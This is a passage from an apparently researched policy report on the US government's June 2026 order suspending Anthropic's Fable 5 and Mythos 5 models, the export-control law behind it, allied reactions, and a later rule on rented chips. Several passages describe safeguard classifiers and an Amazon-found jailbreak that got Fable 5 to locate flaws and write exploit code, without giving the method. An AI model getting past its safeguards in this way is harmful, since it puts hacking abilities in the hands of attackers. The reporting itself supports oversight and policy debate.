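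OpenAI objects to the principle behind Anthropic's rule. In July 2026 it and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The sales are legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," OpenAI told the newspaper. It allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. In June it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported them to the US government.

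OpenAI's approach responds to what a customer does, so it depends on detecting misuse in time. Anthropic's tries to prevent harm that a well-behaved customer might later be forced to cause, but it also shuts out firms that would never have misused the model. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sides with Anthropic, arguing that Chinese firms should not have the most advanced models no matter where they log in.

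Cook predicted in 2025 that Anthropic's rule would raise the question of whether other providers should do the same. Ten months later, Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricted sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including their foreign subsidiaries. While OpenAI and Google continue to sell to those subsidiaries, the subsidiaries lose one American supplier but still have at least two others.

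## What happened when the US government ordered a cutoff in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner's access to two models from its Mythos line. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their own decisions about whom to exclude. Anthropic had been rationing access to Mythos since April because Mythos was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

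### Access to Mythos before June

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Mythos Preview, in April and claimed that it surpassed most human experts at this work. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not put the model on sale. The aim was to let them repair important software before other models with similar skills became widely available. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first partners were mainly American and included government agencies, companies and several banks.

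Britain got early access to Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, tried it on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the attack, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get the model within about a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Before the June order, organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in healthcare, communications, power and water, were using Mythos to scan their own systems. That figure comes from an Anthropic statement cited in a Reuters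 report in The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

The European Union's institutions waited longer. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier hinted at compulsion, saying that once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure to get Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

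Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use Mythos, and an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Heise, citing the Financial Times, reports that one open question was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model. The two sides were still negotiating when the US government stepped in.

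On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement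 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. British customers lost access to the model soon afterwards, although AISI, a British government body, had helped test its safeguards.

### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence from his department. The ban applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg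 report.

Press accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ a little. Reuters, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said he had warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, said he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited export control laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Lutnick seems to have named a danger without giving evidence. Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the national security concern.

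Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. It might have been able to keep a few American customers connected if it knew all their staff were citizens. But it risked prosecution if it let one foreigner through, and the order set no penalty for cutting off too many Americans.

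Anthropic's other models still worked, so customers could switch to them if they knew which of their tools relied on Fable 5. The National Law Review advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems. It also described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

The Commerce Department made the decision without a formal review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said the department had not needed such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had begun asking questions earlier. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* of 18 June said Lutnick's action seemed to be a significant new use of export control powers, with implications for the whole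 American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials himself, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

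Anthropic thought the finding was far too small to justify a recall. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier provider could release a new model.

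By 30 June Anthropic had studied the Amazon report in more detail, and it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But it said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, but its view has some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the curbs, which they said were hampering efforts to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce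 Department, which issued the order. If its researchers did say this about the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed to act within hours.

The government could reply that the particular flaws mattered less than someone getting past the safeguards three days after launch. Anthropic concedes that no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should pull a model from sale. Anthropic pointed out that no agreed standard existed and proposed one.

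Another reported explanation for the order is that the White House feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This comes from a Semafor report, as summarised by the news aggregator FeedBagel in *Trump administration blocks allies from accessing Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos*. The summary is weak evidence, and Anthropic's account of the events doesn't mention this explanation.

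Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company.

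### How allied governments responded

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, and his government reportedly spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a UK exemption. On 16 June a Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, would be "completely illogical", according to a copy of the story in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

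Both remarks came from unnamed people talking to newspapers, so neither is a formal reply from one government to another. Britain may not have made a formal request at all. Starmer's press secretary told Politico that it had not, according to the Russian technology site vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). Officials may have lobbied informally, which would make the denial true in a narrow sense. Either way, Britain got no exemption of its own.

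An exemption would also have been awkward to carry out, because Anthropic would have had to check nationality to readmit British citizens while shutting out other foreigners, and it couldn't do that. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that administration officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world than for one country.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the ban had direct implications for defence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone. On 14 June he told reporters in Ireland that this was what could happen "with over-reliance on certain models", and that it would be a mistake to accept the situation without building alternatives and diversifying, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

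G7 leaders were about to meet in Évian, France, and Lutnick and the heads of the main AI companies would also attend. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, about a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication" with allies and was working on the security concerns.

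At a lunch with Trump on 17 June, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen avoided criticising the order. She said it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for close coordination with Washington and that Europe needed to catch up. French political leaders called for more support for Mistral, the country's main AI developer. The Commission also raised the matter directly with the White House.

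Sources disagree about whether ENISA lost access on 12 June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the European organisations cut off, but it is almost certainly wrong about ENISA. The same article says Anthropic was still in talks to give the agency access days before the order. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the priority was to agree on terms for "future access". The Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September. The agency had an offer that it had not yet been able to take up, so the order may have delayed its access but didn't end it.

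It is less clear whether NATO lost access to Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* lists NATO as a member of Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 organisations, but does not say when it joined. If NATO had the model on 12 June, it lost access along with every other customer. But the claim that NATO lost access comes from the article that was apparently wrong about ENISA.

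### How the two models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in Washington on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the staff worked through the evidence with the government and Amazon.

Some websites prematurely reported that Fable 5 was back. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) said it had returned around 18 or 19 June, and some versions of the story added that there were new nationality checks. The site later withdrew the claim because it could find nothing to support it. On 22 June Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

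The first real change came on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick called them "trusted partners" in the letter, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The G7 leaders had used the same phrase ten days earlier, hoping it would include them.

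Lutnick also dropped the nationality test for these users. A French engineer at an approved American company could now use Mythos 5, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff, but a French company couldn't. The new rule was much easier to enforce because Anthropic only had to know which organisation it was serving.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained off. This is understandable, because Mythos 5 went to organisations that the government had approved one by one, while anybody could buy Fable 5.

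On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

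| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations; ENISA by 10 September |

Foreign users of Mythos 5 remained cut off after the order ended. In its detailed announcement of 30 June, Anthropic said that it had restored the model to "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, domestic and international. The licence requirement had gone by then, but Anthropic was apparently still waiting for the government's agreement before it reconnected those partners. Bove, however, writes that both models were available again to their respective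 users, and a short update that Anthropic posted on 1 July gives the same impression.

### What Anthropic promised, and what Lutnick kept

Anthropic first trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 was slightly more restrictive when customers got it back. Axios noted on 27 June that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

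It also made several longer-term commitments to the US government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen agencies will get early access, so that they can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
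- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic says that some of this continues work it was already doing, so it isn't clear how much it conceded to get the models back. The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would account for how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic would presumably have scored the Amazon finding low on this scale.

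Lutnick gave up very little in return. In his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". When he withdrew the controls four days later, he again noted that the department could reimpose them. He did not say what would justify this or promise notice. Anthropic had never denied that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law and was still asking for one when the order ended.

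### Later models

No later model is known to have come under a similar order, at least up to the end of September 2026, and the evidence for the rest of the year is thinner. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its successor as available to individuals and businesses. Their availability does not rule out an order against another model.

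Since June the US government has relied on requests. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before a general release (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). OpenAI called the reviews of its model unsustainable.

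Foreign governments have also received less access than before. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing when it released the model to approved partners on 1 September, although it gave access to similar American organisations. ENISA did not get the model either. There is no evidence that the US government told Anthropic to withhold it, and ENISA did get OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release that month.

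Later in September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI any new models until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. British officials played down the likely effect. Because this was a request, the companies could lawfully have refused it, but there was also no order to challenge in court.

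## What law allows a government to order a cutoff, and were allies the target in 2026?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the US government's June 2026 order under export control law, so it had legal force, unlike the government's later requests to AI companies. Congress and the Commerce Department built that law around things that one party hands to another, such as machines, software and technical drawings. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a model that stays on its provider's servers and only sends back answers.

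### Exports, deemed exports and private letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exporting civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter may need a licence from BIS before exporting, depending on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. Many controlled items have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code exporters use to look up which restrictions apply.

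An ordinary export sends something, such as chips or source code, out of the United States. A deemed export occurs when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without a green card, the regulations treat that as an export to India. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States.

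BIS usually announces new restrictions in published rules, but it can also tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes BIS typically using these letters to tell a chip company that it needs a licence to supply certain Chinese customers, with broader public restrictions often following. The letters take effect at once, with no period for public comment. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications.

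### The legal basis of the June order

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind. He gave two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

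Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a limited set of countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Danish hospital and a Chinese spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the stated risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. On section 4817, the four House members pointed out in their 18 June letter to Lutnick that the Act requires agencies to consult each other and notify the public before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asked whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

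Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the part of the department that made such assessments. But according to Anthropic, the center's researchers judged Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick's letter demanded a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models" by name, according to the text in News Times. Some reports mistakenly give the legal basis as ECCN 4E091, which was the control list's entry for model weights. Harvard Law Review, which examined the letter after Bloomberg published it, treats classification under an ECCN as another route the department might in principle have taken.

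The entry, ECCN 4E091, came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days and lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the entry covered models with unpublished weights that were trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting those weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 places, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for all others.

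ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, but BIS was not enforcing it. Harvard Law Review writes that the Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS only announced a plan to rescind it then, and promised not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if BIS had been enforcing the entry in June, it would have had little effect on Anthropic's customers, because they never receive any weights.

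### Does answering a query export anything?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, set out three things the government might claim Anthropic was exporting: the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model. He thought the weights were the clearest case because they are an actual piece of technology. But a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, and it might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

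The second theory is that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If certain hacking software is a controlled item, and Fable 5 gives a user in Brazil instructions for building it, that answer might itself be an export. An advantage of this theory is that the user does receive something. But it can't easily justify a ban on answers about cookery or tax. Rozenshtein thought that a complete ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the factual point in dispute. Lutnick also didn't mention answers or say which controlled items they might help someone to build, according to the Harvard Law Review.

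Lutnick's order relied on the third theory, that giving a foreigner access to a model exports the model. BIS had taken the opposite view of similar services for years. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not "release" it, because such access doesn't reveal the technology.

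The government could reply that access to an AI model reveals more than access to ordinary software does, because of distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. With effort, a programmer can recover much of a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The comparison is good but limited, because the exemption concerns foreigners inside the United States and most of Anthropic's foreign customers were outside.

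If access does count as releasing a model, Anthropic might have another defence. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and anyone in a supported country could buy access to Fable 5. This defence would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

Congress has also acted as though existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items as well as their export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had argued for the bill. That makes it harder for the bureau to claim that it already had this power. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's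 *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* named three chip-control measures that congressional leaders had agreed to add to the annual defence bill, and the Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney at Centre Law Group finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical facts later. That is a reasonable argument for acting fast, but it doesn't show that export law was the right tool, because it assumes that access is an export.

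The claim that giving access to a model exports it looks weak under the law as BIS had explained it. The claim about dangerous answers is plausible, but it covers less than the order did. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case is known.

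He didn't withdraw the legal theory. When he readmitted selected users on 26 June, he wrote that they no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). His letter of 30 June, quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026), used similar terms and also mentioned deemed exports.

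The order's legal weakness made no difference in the short run, because Anthropic had to comply at once. Even if a court had later ruled against Lutnick, customers would have been without the two models until the ruling.

### Why other laws fitted less well

In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, asked what else the US government could have used to take the models down for everyone, including Americans. He concluded that it had no clear and immediately usable power to do that.

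One possible legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most US sanctions. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It is hard to describe an American company selling an American model to American users as such a threat, unless the government stresses that foreigners might exploit the model. The Act also protects "informational materials", and a service that produces text might qualify.

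Harvard Law Review notes that sanctions law covers some services, and that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already include certain cloud services. The emergency Act may therefore be better suited to a cutoff that affects only foreigners than to the universal shutdown Christakis had in mind. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the private letter BIS sent to Anthropic, and the protection for informational materials would still be an obstacle.

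The Defense Production Act was a worse fit. It lets the government make companies accept and prioritise defence orders and allocate materials to them. It is meant to get things made, and Christakis doubted that the government could use it to take a product off the market. The United States also has no agency that can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against an unsafe medicine. Ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Christakis took this as a strong sign, though not proof, that officials didn't think they had the power to order a model shut down.

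Export control was quick, but it treats foreigners and Americans differently. In the 1990s, the government used it to restrict exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use encryption at home. Americans lost Fable 5 in June 2026 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If providers get better at checking nationality, a similar order could cut off only foreigners.

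### Were allies the target?

French politicians from the far right to the far left took the order as proof that Europe depended too heavily on American technology. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of France as a digital colony. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order more carefully on 15 June, as a further and unprecedented step towards the "practical normalisation" of cutting off foreign customers. The council, which advises on AI and digital policy, called for European computing power and European models.

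Christakis thought the kill-switch charge was wrong. In his view, officials wanted the models down for everyone and distinguished foreigners from Americans only because the one law available to them did. His main evidence was that the government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which would have affected Americans too. Rozenshtein reports a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that the company refused. Officials also seem to have accepted the worldwide shutdown without complaint, and they would presumably have objected if they had meant to keep the models for Americans.

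The law does not fully explain the order's breadth, however. Export controls can distinguish allies from rivals, as ECCN 4E091 did when it favoured 18 places. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but Lutnick chose to cover the whole world. That choice is also consistent with Christakis's account. Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so an order limited to such countries would probably have left Fable 5 on sale, and the order had to be broader if the aim was to get the model withdrawn.

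Christakis's account, written in the first days after the order when nobody had access, fits events after 26 June less well. Lutnick then readmitted some US organisations to Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees, while British banks and other allied institutions stayed cut off. No statute forced him to leave them out, since he was naming the exempt organisations one by one. He may simply have started with organisations that the government knew and that ran important American infrastructure. Still, for those four days Americans had a model that their allies had lost, and the law no longer required that distinction.

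A third possibility is that the target was Anthropic. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, given the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Christakis also allows for this motive, which would again mean that the allies were affected without being the target.

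The council presented the order as a restriction on non-US users, which describes its wording but not its effect on Americans. The council's claim about normalisation doesn't require a plot against Europe, only that such cutoffs become easier to repeat. Christakis accepts that Europe's dependence is real and that one government took a leading model away from the world at short notice on undisclosed evidence. He also thinks nationality is a poor test of danger, because the order shut out a French engineer defending a hospital network but did not cover an American criminal.

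The evidence favours Christakis on what officials intended on 12 June. The evidence for the council's claim is weaker, because one order, withdrawn after 18 days, doesn't establish a practice. The order did set a precedent, however, and in Hoefer (2026), *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, a Washington lobbyist warns that individual enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody debated. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme.

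Britain lost access because of a dispute between the US government and an American company. Being a bystander would not be much comfort to an ally, because Britain could have tried to settle a dispute of its own with Washington but had no part in this one.

### The November rule on rented computing power

In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to another remote service, rented computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips had been able to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

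The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among the 22. A Singapore firm with a Shenzhen parent therefore counts as Chinese, much as it does under Anthropic's ownership rule.

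The threshold, which WilmerHale calls notably low, is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling its peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and multiplying the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. BIS adds together the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between two connected sites.

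Data centres that were already serving these companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing future chip supplies. BIS decides each application individually. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. None of the five countries is under an arms embargo, so the government deliberately treated other buyers in friendly or neutral countries less favourably than American companies there.

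| | Order of 12 June 2026 | Rule of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Foreigners' use of two named models | Supplying chips to foreign data centres that rent out computing power, and to five countries |
| Which remote users it restricts | All foreign persons | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, 22 countries or Macau, above the threshold |
| How the government imposed it | Private letter to one company | Published rule, with comments accepted afterwards |
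| Time to comply | About 90 minutes | 90 days for existing remote services |

The rule governs rented chips, not queries to a model, and it has a different legal basis from the June order. BIS can claim continuing authority over the chips because they have left the United States, whereas a model on servers in Virginia has not. The National Law Review (2026) explains that if a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the chips have not moved. The rule's text doesn't cover chips in US data centres.

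The boundary is less clear when a provider runs its models abroad. WilmerHale reads the rule as covering a data centre that knowingly rents to a permitted customer who then supplies AI models to a Chinese company. It also finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate. This could affect Microsoft, which has served OpenAI's models to Chinese customers from places such as Singapore. How BIS would count the chips behind such a service is uncertain.

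BIS had told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has authority for every part of the rule without the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed. BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a covered company was the main remote user of a data centre. It wants companies that broke that requirement to report themselves, though many of them had thought their business was legal.

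Officials are evidently willing to license remote services without waiting for Congress. The decision came from above BIS, which said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. But the same rule abolished ECCN 4E091, the government's only standing control on model weights, while tightening control of chips. To restrict another model, the government would have to send another letter or write a new control. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, and publish the technical features that concern it. Providers and their customers could then see in advance which models might need a licence.

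## How complete were the cutoffs, and what did they cost?

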